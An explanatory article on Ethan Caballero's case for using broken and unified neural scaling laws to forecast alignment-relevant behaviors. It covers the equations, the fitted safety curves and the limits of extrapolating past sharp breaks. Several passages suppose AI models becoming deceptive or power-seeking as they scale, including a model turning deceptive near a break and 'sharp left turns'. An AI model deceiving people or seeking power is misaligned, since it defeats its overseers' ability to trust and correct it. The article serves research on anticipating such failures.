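# Ethan Caballero's argument that scaling laws should forecast alignment-relevant behaviors

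## What Caballero argues, and the ideas the argument uses

Ethan Caballero is a machine-learning researcher at Mila, an artificial-intelligence institute in Montreal. He argues that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, is largely a forecasting problem. Researchers can already predict how some properties of a neural network will change as the network grows. Caballero wants them to do the same for honesty, controllability and other safety-related properties, so that they can predict problems before they appear in a working system. He set out the argument in a podcast interview in the spring of 2022. He and his co-authors have since published two equations meant to put it into practice, the broken neural scaling law (2022) and the unified neural scaling law (2026).

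### Scaling laws and what they predict

A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, its parameters, until it does well on a training objective. Developers scale a network up by giving it more parameters, more training data or more computing power ("compute"). A neural scaling law is an equation that relates one of these quantities to a measured result. The usual one is a power law with a constant added:

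$$y = a + b x^{-c}$$

Here *x* is the scale, *y* is the error, and *a* is the error that would remain at any scale. Researchers find *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the equation to results from networks they have trained. If *a* is zero and *c* is 0.3, every tenfold increase in *x* roughly halves the error.

Because the quantities span many orders of magnitude, researchers usually draw them on a log-log plot, a graph on which each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by the same factor. A power law with no floor is a straight line on such a plot, since log *y* = log *b* − *c* log *x*. Researchers can therefore extrapolate by training a few small networks, drawing a line through their results, and extending it to predict the error of a network that nobody can yet afford to train.

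Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace scaling laws to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues, who modelled test error as a power law in the amount of training data. Later groups found the same form for model size and compute. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) gives the standard view that language models' error typically falls as a power law with scale and that bigger models rarely do worse. The paper also warns that these laws average over very mixed test material, which scale affects unevenly.

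Most of this success concerns what Caballero calls upstream performance, which is how well a network does on the objective and data that developers trained it on. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the upstream task was predicting the next word. Downstream performance is any other measurement people care about, such as accuracy on an exam or the share of outputs that are toxic. In The Inside View's 2022 interview *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he said that nobody cares much about upstream performance and that it was just the first thing people learned to predict.

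Downstream curves are less regular. Some are non-monotonic, meaning they change direction. In double descent, for instance, test performance improves with scale, then gets worse, then improves again. Other metrics get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling*, the write-up of a public contest that offered prizes for examples, presents evidence of it on 11 datasets. One cause it identifies is that models tend to repeat memorized text instead of following the instructions in the prompt.

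### Alignment as a question about curves

When asked to define alignment, Caballero used the AI company Anthropic's definition, that models should be helpful, honest and harmless, and called it practical. He also drew his own distinction based on the shape of curves. He said that downstream metrics that improve monotonically are roughly what people call capabilities, and that those that may not are what people advertise as alignment.

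Toxicity was Caballero's present-day example. His examples for the future were interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what happens inside a network, and controllability. He argued that interpretability currently improves with scale, citing CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, whose internal representations make more sense as it is scaled up. He could imagine that trend reversing once a system forms concepts that humans can't comprehend, just as a dog can't comprehend calculus. He suggested that any benchmark that relies on prompting already partly measures controllability, and that scores could rise for a long time, then fall once systems become superintelligent. He presented both cases as thought experiments and offered no data showing either trend reversing.

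Caballero summarized this in the slogan "all alignment is inverse scaling problems", which he said infuriates some people. His interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, objected that inverse scaling means getting worse, which is different from failing to improve. Caballero accepted the distinction and said he had used the phrase "not improve monotonically" to cover both metrics that decline throughout and metrics that improve for a long time and then drop sharply.

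Trazzi was right about the usual meaning of the phrase, but the wider sense includes the more worrying case, in which a metric improves at first and then declines. Cheap experiments reveal a metric that declines from the start, but they give no warning about one that has improved in every model built so far, and people may have come to rely on it by the time it starts to decline.

The shape of a curve is a poor definition of alignment, though. Double descent makes the error curve of ordinary machine translation change direction, and nobody regards translation error as an alignment problem. Honesty would also still be an alignment property if it improved at every scale. Caballero's argument works without the definition, because it requires only the weaker claim that some properties people depend on for safety might change direction.

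### Why a fix needs an equation

Suppose researchers invent a training method that makes models more honest. They will test it on models they can afford to train, but they want to know whether it will also work on larger ones. Caballero told The Inside View that answering this requires "the actual functional form", the type of equation the metric follows. Without it, nobody can say whether a method that suppresses inverse scaling today will still do so at a trillion parameters. He said that everything people do in alignment will be "very contrived" until they have the functional form.

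Suppose untreated models of every size give dishonest answers 20 percent of the time, and a new method lowers that to 5 percent in a one-billion-parameter model. If the treated rate doubles with each tenfold increase in size, it reaches 10 percent at ten billion parameters and 20 percent at a hundred billion, where the method no longer helps. At a trillion, the rate is 40 percent, so the method makes the model less honest. This trend matters more than the result at any one size, and tests at three sizes would reveal it where a single test would not.

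The same problem arises for capabilities. Caballero and colleagues note that the methods that perform best at small scale often stop being the best at larger scales. They want better scaling laws for this reason and for safety. When someone on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, stated that robustness had no quantitative scaling laws yet, Caballero pointed to some for adversarial robustness, which is a network's ability to cope with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it.

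Three points are enough to extrapolate a line only if the line stays straight. A simple power law can only rise or only fall, so it cannot express the kind of reversal that Caballero worries about. The broken neural scaling law can, because it joins several power laws smoothly into one curve. The transition between one nearly straight segment and the next is called a break.

### The dispute over predictability

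Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) doubted that such forecasts were possible. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, they accepted that a model's overall loss follows a scaling law but argued that its specific abilities do not change as predictably. Any one task covers only a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compared specific abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages.

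Their clearest example was arithmetic. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on a broad test of knowledge. It scored under 30 percent (guessing gives 25) at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60 percent at 280 billion. The group warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, and that studies of harm in small models may not reflect what happens in large ones. If that is right, Caballero's programme fails at its main step, which is to forecast the behaviour of large models from measurements of small ones.

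Caballero brought the paper up himself in the interview, complaining that the Anthropic group says "we can't predict it". He replied "nah, I don't believe", but offered little argument. He made a better one later in 2022 in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, where he and his colleagues define "emergent" behavior as any scaling behavior with at least one break. On this view, the jump in addition performance is a sharp bend in a curve that follows a scaling law, and it can be predicted with enough data close enough to the bend.

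One of Anthropic's results supports Caballero's argument. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of generated text rises smoothly with model size, so extrapolating from small models would have correctly predicted the direction of the change. But besides pointing to abrupt changes, they also argued that language models accept such open-ended inputs that whole areas of ability may stay unknown until someone happens to test for them.

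To illustrate this, they gave models descriptions of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and had the models predict who would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, an algorithm for scoring that risk. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. This ratio also rose smoothly with model size from around 12 billion parameters. A smooth curve would not have helped anyone foresee these results, because nobody had a reason to test a language model on recidivism. An equation can extend a curve only after someone has decided what to measure, and Caballero conceded in the interview that deciding this is hard for deception.

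### The safety case, and the worry about speeding up AI

The ethics statement of *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* gives the fullest version of the safety argument. Caballero and colleagues think it fairly likely that variants of smoothly broken power laws are the "true" form of how many, perhaps all, things involving neural networks scale. They write that earlier equations work poorly for safety-relevant evaluations, especially any that might change direction in larger future systems. They argue that a better equation could help forecast new capabilities such as reasoning, or behaviors such as deception or dishonesty, "and thus help avoid unpleasant surprises".

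The statement also raises the objection that an equation for forecasting alignment metrics forecasts capabilities too, so publishing it might speed up progress on powerful AI more than progress on safety. Its counter-argument is that alignment researchers will also move faster, because they will be able to extrapolate their own methods. Trazzi had raised the same worry in the interview. He suggested that someone else, perhaps the scaling-law researcher Jared Kaplan, would find the equation anyway, and that Caballero's work would only make it available sooner. Caballero doubted that anyone else would find it, and said that alignment cannot make progress without it either.

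This reply shows that both fields gain, but the objection was that capabilities might gain more. The only real argument against that is that older equations already work tolerably well for upstream loss, so an equation whose curve can bend helps most with metrics that bend, which may include safety metrics. Yet coding and arithmetic are also downstream metrics, and they are commercially valuable. Ganguli and colleagues observed that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models by letting a developer calculate what a given sum will buy. Better downstream forecasts would presumably reduce that risk further.

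Fitting the equation takes many trained models, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that this may give organizations with more compute more foresight than, say, universities.

Caballero told The Inside View that enormous economic and military incentives select for the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever anyone would prefer. This is partly why he is relaxed about speed. He thinks it makes sense to work out which route is fastest and minimize the "alignment tax" on it, meaning the extra burden of making the system safe. In their slides on *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) called the fastest path "the only path that matters" because it is the one that people will deploy. They recommended aiming for the path that scales best on all the downstream evaluations that matter, for both capabilities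 and alignment. They guessed that the bottleneck is probably compute for capabilities and data or measurement for alignment.

If competition fixes the route AI development takes, then forecasting capabilities is a kind of safety work, because it helps alignment researchers know which systems to prepare for. The objection that Caballero's research speeds up capabilities is then much weaker. But both conclusions depend heavily on the premise, which he asserts more than he defends. When Trazzi jokingly proposed slowing things down with nuclear weapons, Caballero answered that whoever was on the fastest path would be powerful enough to deter an attack. He did not discuss regulation or agreements between developers. Anyone who thinks those could change the route or the pace has reason to count faster capabilities as a real drawback of his research.

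In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend the equation to several quantities that vary at once. Their safety argument is shorter than the earlier one. They write in the introduction that accurate forecasting is critical for AI safety because predicting the emergence of new capabilities is essential to developing and deploying advanced systems responsibly. The 2022 introduction contained nearly the same sentence. The new introduction does not mention deception or dishonesty, which the earlier ethics statement named.

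### Four premises

Put together, the argument depends on four premises, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Researchers can measure the property. There must be a test whose score tracks honesty, say, in large models as well as small ones.
2. The property varies lawfully with scale. Once researchers average out the noise between training runs, its values must lie on some regular curve, even if the curve bends.
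3. One family of equations describes that variation. Otherwise a researcher facing a new metric would not know which type of curve to fit.
4. Affordable small runs reveal what larger ones will do. A curve that researchers can draw only after training the large model gives no warning.

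## The equation and the alignment data it was fitted to

Caballero proposes the broken neural scaling law (BNSL) as the single family of equations. Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysics, where researchers use "smoothly broken" power laws to describe data such as cosmic ray energies.

### How the equation bends

The equation is:

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0} \, g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n, \qquad g_i = \bigl[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{-c_i f_i}$$

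Here *x* is again the scale and *y* the measured result. Break *i* contributes the factor *g*ᵢ, which multiplies the power law in front. The constants do the following:

- *n* is the number of breaks. With no breaks, the equation is the ordinary power law plus a constant.
- *a* is the limit that *y* approaches at unlimited scale if the curve keeps falling.
- *b* sets the height of the curve.
- *c*₀ is the steepness of the first segment. A positive value means that *y* falls as scale grows.
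- *c*ᵢ is the change in steepness at break *i*.
- *d*ᵢ is the scale at which break *i* happens.
- *f*ᵢ is the sharpness of break *i*. A smaller value makes the bend more abrupt.

When *x* is far below *d*, the term (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*) in each factor is almost zero, so the factor is about 1 and has almost no effect. When *x* is far above *d*, the factor is close to a power law. If *a* is zero and there is a single break, the slope on a log-log plot is −*c*₀ before the break and −(*c*₀ + *c*₁) after it. If those slopes have opposite signs, the curve switches between rising and falling.

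An invented failure rate has *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c*₀ = 0.2 and one break at *d* = 10,000, with *c*₁ = −0.5 and *f* = 0.1. The slope is −0.2 before the break and +0.3 after it.

| Scale (*x*) | Power law without the break | BNSL with the break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 63% |

A researcher who extended the ordinary power law from the first two rows would underestimate the last failure rate by a factor of ten. Whether BNSL would have predicted it better from the same two rows depends on how sharp and how distant the break is.

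Earlier equations cannot produce the right-hand column. The slope of *y* = *ax*ᵇ + *c* is *abx*ᵇ⁻¹, which has the same sign at every scale because *x* is always positive. Caballero and colleagues show that the same is true of a variant with a delayed start. A fourth equation, which Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai proposed in 2022, gives exactly one scale for each value of *y*. It cannot reverse either, because a curve that reverses passes through the same value twice, as the invented failure rate does when it is 25 percent at *x* = 1,000 and again at about 46,000.

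Each break adds three constants to the equation, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments BNSL can fit any smooth curve in one variable. A close fit to existing results is therefore weak evidence for the equation. The useful test is whether it predicts results that the researchers left out of the fit.

### Fitting and the benchmark results

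Caballero and colleagues fit the equation by trying a coarse grid of values for every constant, then refining the best combination with a standard curve-fitting routine. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the few largest-scale points meant for fitting and keeping whichever number best predicts them. Researchers can use the same check to decide whether to drop small-scale points from before a sharp break. None of these choices uses the held-out points reserved for judging the final extrapolation.

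Caballero and colleagues described their curve fitting and shared their analysis code, which is better documentation than the field usually provides. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that 28 described their curve fitting and 19 shared their analysis code.

The fitting procedure is awkward for safety metrics, however, because it minimizes errors in log(*y* + 1) instead of log *y* to keep the arithmetic stable. If *y* is a failure rate written as a fraction, mistaking 0.1 percent for 0.2 percent adds about as much error as mistaking 20 percent for 20.1 percent, so the doubling of a rare failure rate has little effect on the fit.

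The main comparison uses a benchmark from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in which scale is the amount of training data. The benchmark has 72 vision tasks, in which models learn to classify pictures of birds, objects and other things from a few examples per class. It also has 20 language tasks, including translation, next-word prediction and questions about dates and units. BNSL gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69.44 percent of the vision tasks, compared with 13.89 percent for the next best equation. On the language tasks, the figures were 75 percent and 10 percent.

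The size of the advantage varies a lot. On one task using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ordinary power law with a constant was off by roughly 13 percent and BNSL by less than 1 percent. But in a 2022 workshop version of the paper, Caballero and colleagues reported that BNSL's average error was 0.86 times that of the best earlier equation, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than its share of wins might suggest.

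BNSL was also much less accurate than competing equations in some cases. On one task that uses photographs of everyday objects, its error was more than twice that of the ordinary power law. Caballero and colleagues attribute such failures to fitting data that ended near or before a break, with too few points to distinguish it from noise. Someone forecasting a safety metric that was about to reverse would have the same problem.

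All of these benchmark tasks measure capabilities. The results are good evidence that BNSL extrapolates capability curves better than its four alternatives as training data grows, but they provide no direct evidence about honesty or controllability.

### Six safety-related curves

The full paper, which Caballero and colleagues published at ICLR in 2023, presents its safety evidence in the appendix. Its abstract includes alignment in the list of tasks, which the workshop version's list did not. For each curve, they fitted BNSL to another group's published results at smaller scales and compared its prediction with at least one held-out result at a larger scale.

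Four of the six curves use data from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants on people's judgments of their replies. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, studied whether language models can predict if their answers are correct. The other two curves use data from Xie and Yuille (2019), who studied image classifiers under attack in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, and from Ko and colleagues (2023), who studied fairness in ensembles, which are groups of networks that make predictions together.

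| Property | Quantity scaled | Measured result | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness after human feedback | Parameters | Elo rating from people's preferences | Bai and colleagues |
| Helpful, honest and harmless choices after distillation | Parameters | Error rate | Bai and colleagues |
| Detection of unusual requests | Parameters | Ability to separate unusual from ordinary requests | Bai and colleagues |
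| Calibration | Parameters | Expected calibration error | Kadavath and colleagues |
| Adversarial robustness | Network depth | Performance under attack | Xie and Yuille |
| Fairness | Networks in the ensemble | Accuracy relative to one network | Ko and colleagues |

The curve that Caballero and colleagues label "AI alignment" plots helpfulness. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another wins about ten out of eleven comparisons.

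The rating measures what crowdworkers prefer, which is not always what is true. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. They also rated harmlessness separately, and found that it often conflicts with helpfulness. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Caballero and colleagues extrapolated only the helpfulness rating, so they did not test the more safety-relevant half of the data.

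In the helpful, honest and harmless test, a model has to prefer the better of two replies. The models had gone through context distillation, in which researchers prompt a model to behave well and then train a model to behave that way without the prompt. Only one of the points used to fit the equation lay beyond the last break. Caballero and colleagues argue that the points before the break must have helped, since one point isn't enough to determine a line.

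Of the six curves, this one comes closest to measuring honesty, but it averages honesty with two other properties, so the overall score can be good even when honesty lags behind. Bai and colleagues' best preference model, which they trained to score replies, was right on 86 percent of the comparisons. The three it got most confidently wrong were all failures of honesty and accuracy, in which it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

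**Detection of unusual requests.** The detector is meant to spot requests unlike those the assistant normally receives, so that the assistant can refuse strange or harmful ones. It had seen 30 examples of unusual requests. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random unusual request as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The score measures a safeguard, which is useful to forecast, but not how the assistant behaves when the detector misses a request.

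Expected calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is in its answers and how often it is right. Kadavath and colleagues measured it on multiple-choice questions. Some kinds of honesty require calibration, since a model whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy will mislead people by accident, but a perfectly calibrated model could still lie.

To study adversarial robustness, Xie and Yuille trained networks on adversarially altered images, then tested them against an attack that refined its changes to each image over 2,000 steps. Increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points but improved ordinary image classification by only 0.5 points. Robustness was still improving at 638 layers.

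The score depends heavily on the attack. One network that Xie and Yuille trained with an earlier defence was 38.1 percent accurate against a 10-step attack and 2.1 percent accurate against a 2,000-step attack. A robustness curve therefore forecasts performance against only one kind of attack, and the curve for a stronger attack could be very different.

The fairness data come from Ko and colleagues, who compared the ten classes of small images that their networks recognized worst (the "minority" group) with the ten they recognized best (the "majority" group). The curves relate each group's accuracy gain to the number of networks in the ensemble. Who benefits from scale is a legitimate question, but these groups are categories of images rather than people, and scale here means the number of networks rather than the size of a model.

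### How much the six curves support

The main problem is the small number of data points. Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the last. With at least one result held out, no more than six remain for fitting, and a BNSL with one break has six constants. A curve that flexible can usually pass close to every fitted point whether or not the equation is right. The only evidence for the equation is therefore how well it predicts the held-out result, and a single success could be luck.

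Caballero and colleagues describe this difficulty when they discuss GPT-3, for which OpenAI published results at eight model sizes. They show that for some tasks, seven points were enough to predict the eighth. For many others, they write, results vary so much between training runs that an accurate forecast needs considerably more than seven. They do not say how they chose the alignment curves. If they looked for curves that a few points could predict, the successes are weak evidence of how well the equation would forecast a new safety metric.

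A simpler law than BNSL might have predicted some of the six safety-related curves just as well. The paper reports the errors of rival equations for the main benchmarks, but not for these curves. The forecasts are also retrospective, since other groups had already published the results. A forecast published before anyone trained the larger model would be much stronger evidence.

The most important gap is that the paper does not present any of the six curves as an example of a reversal, Caballero's main reason for wanting a curve that can bend back. Its section on non-monotonic scaling uses two cases of double descent in machine translation, and robustness was still rising in the deepest network that Xie and Yuille tried. None of the six curves measures deception either. In their conference slides, Caballero and colleagues end the list of metrics that the equation might cover with "~Anything??",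 but they had no data on the metrics that worry them most.

A result in the Anthropic paper would have been a harder test of the equation. Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on ordinary language tasks. In models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, the same training raised scores when the prompt contained no examples. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that naive extrapolation from small models could lead alignment researchers to the wrong conclusion. To forecast the switch, researchers would fit one curve to the scores of models with the training and another to the scores of models without it, then predict where the curves cross. This is the forecast Caballero wants for alignment methods, but the appendix does not include it.

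### The unified neural scaling law

BNSL takes one input at a time, but developers usually change several together. In May 2026, Caballero and colleagues published the unified neural scaling law (UNSL), a single equation that can take model size, training data, training steps and other settings as inputs.

The equation's core is a BNSL in which powers of the inputs multiply one another. If *x*₁ is model size and *x*₂ is the amount of data, a break happens wherever *x*₁ᵖ*x*₂^*q* reaches a fixed value *d*. When *p* and *q* are both positive, a larger model reaches the break with less data. Caballero and colleagues add separate terms for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data that a bigger model cannot overcome. Other terms cover overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely, and badly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment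 during training).

UNSL also has a ceiling for metrics that cannot exceed a maximum. If *F* stands for the rest of the equation, the outermost layer is:

$$y = a_0 + \left(\frac{1}{F} + \frac{1}{a_2}\right)^{-1}$$

The constant *a*₀ is the best achievable value, and *a*₂ sets the ceiling. With *a*₀ = 0 and *a*₂ = 1, an *F* of 0.1 gives about 0.09, and an *F* of 100 gives 0.99. The ceiling fixes a defect in BNSL, whose curve for the invented failure rate rises above 100 percent beyond *x* = 4.6 million unless a second break flattens it. The new fitting procedure also adds only a tiny number to *y* before taking logarithms, so it no longer neglects small failure rates.

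Reversals get a different treatment too. Caballero and colleagues report that every reversal they observed looked like the sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. For the invented failure rate, the sum would be:

$$y = x^{-0.2} + 0.01x^{0.3}$$

With *f* = 2 instead of 0.1, the earlier curve gives a rate of 44 percent at *x* = 100, 33 percent at 1,000, 32 percent at 10,000 and 42 percent at 100,000. Progress almost stops before the rate starts to rise, which would give researchers some warning if safety metrics reversed in the same way. However, the paper's examples of this pattern are overfitting and settings such as the learning rate, and there is no particular reason to assume that honesty would follow it.

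UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of 23 downstream image classification tasks, and the next best equation on 5. On language, UNSL extrapolated best on 8 of 9 tasks, and the next best equation on 1. The runners-up were simplified versions of UNSL that Caballero and colleagues built to test which parts of the equation mattered. The two equations from earlier research were not the best on any task. The comparison therefore supports both the multi-variable approach and most of the added structure, although nine language tasks are a small sample.

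None of UNSL's tests uses an alignment metric. Besides vision and language, the appendix covers a video game, longer reasoning on a mathematics competition, network width and depth, and batch size (how many examples a network processes per training step). Alignment researchers still have a use for an equation with several inputs, because the effect of safety training may depend on both the amount of training and the size of the model. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had already measured how the accuracy of their preference models varied with both.

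## How far ahead a scaling curve can be extrapolated

Caballero's argument depends on small, affordable runs predicting what larger ones will do. He and his co-authors tested this on a problem small enough to run thousands of times, and found a limit on extrapolation that averaging over more runs cannot remove.

### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so they could train with more than 1,000 seeds (random starting points) at every dataset size and average the results to reduce noise. The resulting curve breaks sharply at around 415 examples, after which performance improves much faster.

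BNSL extrapolated this curve accurately only when the fitted points included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the accurate forecast reached at most 1.4 times the largest fitted size.

To see how much of the problem was noise, they treated the fitted equation as the truth and generated exact points from it, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. They still needed points from training sets of at least 415 examples. Without noise, they needed data only up to the break rather than past it, but they still couldn't predict the break usefully far in advance.

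They drew three implications:

1. If a curve has a sufficiently sharp break, the largest fitted point cannot be too small, even with unlimited seeds.
2. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.
3. If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted point, data from before it are often useless for extrapolation.

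Researchers can forecast far along a scaling curve if it has no more sharp breaks. In another test in the same paper, BNSL extrapolated accurately to scales more than 100,000 times larger than the largest one used to fit it. But a long run of accurate forecasts does not rule out a sharp break at a larger scale.

### Why only smoother breaks give warning

The invented failure rate from the previous section shows where the limit comes from. It falls at first and has a break at *x* = 10,000, after which it rises. Suppose that a researcher can afford runs only up to *x* = 1,000, a tenth of the way there. At that scale, the break multiplies the plain power law by:

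$$\bigl[1 + 0.1^{1/f}\bigr]^{0.5f}$$

If *f* is 0.1, the term 0.1^(1/*f*) is one ten-billionth, and the curve departs from the power law by about 5 parts in a trillion. If *f* is 2, the term is 0.32, and the curve departs from the power law by about 32%.

| Sharpness (*f*) | Departure at *x* = 100 | Departure at *x* = 1,000 | Scale at which the rate starts to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 parts in 10²² | 5 parts in a trillion | 9,600 |
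| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 6,700 |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 4,400 |

Small runs contain information about a smooth break, because it affects the curve long before the failure rate starts to rise, but they contain almost none about a sharp break. Suppose a single run typically misses the true rate by 10 percent. Averaging four runs halves that error to 5 percent, which is as large as the departure when *f* is 1. Reducing the error to 5 parts in a trillion would take about 4 × 10²⁰ runs.

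Researchers can misread a curve even when it visibly departs from its early trend. With *f* = 2, the failure rate is 65 percent at *x* = 10, 44 percent at 100 and 33 percent at 1,000. An ordinary power law with a floor of 22 percent passes through all three points, but it predicts a rate of 25 percent at *x* = 100,000, where the true rate is 42 percent. Researchers can tell whether the slowing decline will reverse or level off only if they have enough precise points.

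### What Caballero conceded in 2022

In November 2022, Trazzi published quotations from a second conversation with Caballero, about BNSL. A reader objected that the equation cannot determine when the next break will occur. Caballero replied that this depends on *f*. He said the equation can locate the next break if the break is smooth enough and a very large number of seeds is used, but not if the break is too sharp. In the conversation, he had put the number of seeds needed at ten to thousands. He also thought researchers might foresee several future breaks at once if all of them were wide enough to "bleed" into one another.

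The reader was therefore right about sharp breaks. Trazzi acknowledged in a footnote to his write-up that the method depends heavily on the assumption of enough training runs. He wrote that the need for so many runs made the method purely theoretical for large language models at that time.

Trazzi also warned that if researchers have to train models close to a break to forecast deception, one of those models might already be deceptive. Caballero found this plausible but answered that the change "doesn't get dramatic until basically after the break has happened". He said that with enough compute for a huge number of seeds, researchers would not need any points from where the new slope is steepest.

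That answer fits the noiseless simulation better than the real experiment. Even with more than 1,000 seeds at each size, he and his co-authors needed data from the addition task at 1.7 times beyond the break. If deception followed a similar curve, researchers working with real data might have to train models in which deception was already increasing quickly.

Caballero recommended BNSL in a comment as a way to extrapolate benchmark scores. Lukas Finnveden suggested in reply that, to a first approximation, the method finds the last stretch of data that forms a straight line on a log-log plot and extends that line. He added that this leaves out cases in which the curve is shifting slowly from one power law to another. The third implication largely supports his description for sharp breaks. But slow shifts give advance warning, so BNSL could do more for safety in those cases than extending a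 straight line would.

### Looking for an earlier signal

Researchers might also get earlier warning by measuring the probability a model gives to an answer. A 2022 online post argued that this may let them see "sharp left turns" coming, which are hypothetical sudden jumps in an AI system's capabilities that its alignment fails to keep up with. The post noted that on some tasks where accuracy suddenly rises at a certain model size, the probability of the correct answer had been rising smoothly all along. It proposed tracking the probability of power-seeking or deceptive answers in the same way, before models start to give them.

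A gradual change can look sudden when a model must get several things right at once to score. Suppose a model must get four digits right to score a point, and its errors on the digits are independent. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 6 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 41 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 81 percent. Someone who tracked per-digit accuracy would see progress well before the score rose sharply.

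The post's author later clarified that such trends might show whether a dangerous behavior will emerge, but not when. Commenters raised good objections even to this weaker claim. One pointed out that the post showed smooth curves only for tasks on which performance eventually jumped. If the curves are equally smooth for tasks on which it never jumps, their smoothness doesn't help predict a jump. Another noted that in one published example, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and diverged only after about 10²² training operations. A rising probability of a deceptive answer might likewise mean only that the model was becoming more coherent.

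In 2023, Caballero responded to the post by referring readers to his paper's section on the limits of predictability. His point applies to the substitute metric too, since the probability of an answer has its own scaling curve, which may also have sharp breaks. A better metric helps if it turns a sharp break into a smooth one, but such a metric may not exist. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity of downstream scaling.

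### Sparse parity and breaks in several dimensions

In the version of sparse parity that Caballero and colleagues used to test the unified neural scaling law, a network receives 40 bits and must determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. It has to learn from examples which four bits matter, out of 91,390 possible sets. For the first few hundred training steps, its error rate doesn't visibly improve, and neither does its loss, the smoother metric usually used to detect early progress.

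They averaged more than 100 seeds for each point and varied both network size and the number of training steps. UNSL extrapolated the results accurately, in one test to networks ten times larger trained for ten times as many steps. They also varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900 and report that a small number was enough.

The position of those points mattered more. In a noiseless simulation, extrapolation past a break was accurate only when the region enclosed by the fitted points came close enough to that break. The paper gives no general rule for how close is enough. The result agrees with the one for four-digit addition, although the task and equation are different and there are two inputs instead of one.

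Having two inputs may still help in practice. A break in UNSL can depend on network size and training steps together, so a small network trained for a long time might reach the same break as a large one trained briefly. Researchers could then approach the break in whichever way takes the least compute. This would not help if the break depended on size alone.

### Reversals may be smoother than other breaks

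The sum of two power laws that Caballero and colleagues saw in every reversal has the general form:

$$y = b x^{-c} + g x^{h}$$

In BNSL, sharpness and the change in slope are separate constants, so a small change in slope can still be abrupt. In the sum, the change in slope determines the sharpness. Taking out the first term as a factor gives:

$$y = b x^{-c}\left[1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{c+h}\right]$$

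Here *d* is the scale at which the two terms are equal. The slope on a log-log plot rises by *c* + *h*, from −*c* to +*h*. Comparing this with the BNSL equation gives *f* = 1/(*c* + *h*). The invented failure rate changes slope by 0.5, so its *f* would have to be 2, the smoothest case in the table. A sharpness of *f* = 0.1 would require the slope to change by 10, and a curve with a slope of 10 rises ten-billion-fold for every tenfold increase in scale.

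The same formula shows how early a reversal would be visible. A tenth of the way to *d*, the rising term adds 10^−(*c*+*h*) of the falling term's value, where *c*+*h* is the change in slope. That is 32 percent for a change of 0.5, 10 percent for a change of 1, and 1 percent for a change of 2. Gentler reversals would therefore be visible earlier.

If safety metrics reversed in this way, researchers would get earlier warning of a decline than the addition experiment suggests, though the UNSL paper does not draw this conclusion. In the reversals it covers, two opposing effects are present at every scale and one gradually overtakes the other. A failure of honesty might have that structure if scale steadily improved a model's knowledge and strengthened its incentive to mislead. But a model that started to deceive only once it could recognize an opportunity might behave more like the addition task.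 Nobody yet has data that would show which pattern such failures would follow.

### Independent tests

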